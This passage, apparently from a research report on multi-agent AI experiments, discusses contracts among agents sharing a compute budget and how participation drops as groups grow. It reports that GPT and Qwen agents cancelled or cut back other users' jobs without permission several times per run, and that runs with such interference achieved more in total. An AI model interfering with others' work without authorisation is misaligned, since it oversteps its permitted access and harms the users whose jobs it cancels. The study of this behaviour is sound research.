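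A rule against interfering with other users might lower overall performance. In the shared-budget setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it. A contract that protected everyone's jobs would therefore need to let users give up a less valuable job in return for compensation.

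The agents would also have to take part in the negotiations. As the groups sharing a budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for one version of GPT-5.6. A contract that needed all sixteen signatures would probably never take effect in such a group, even if drafting it required no resources.
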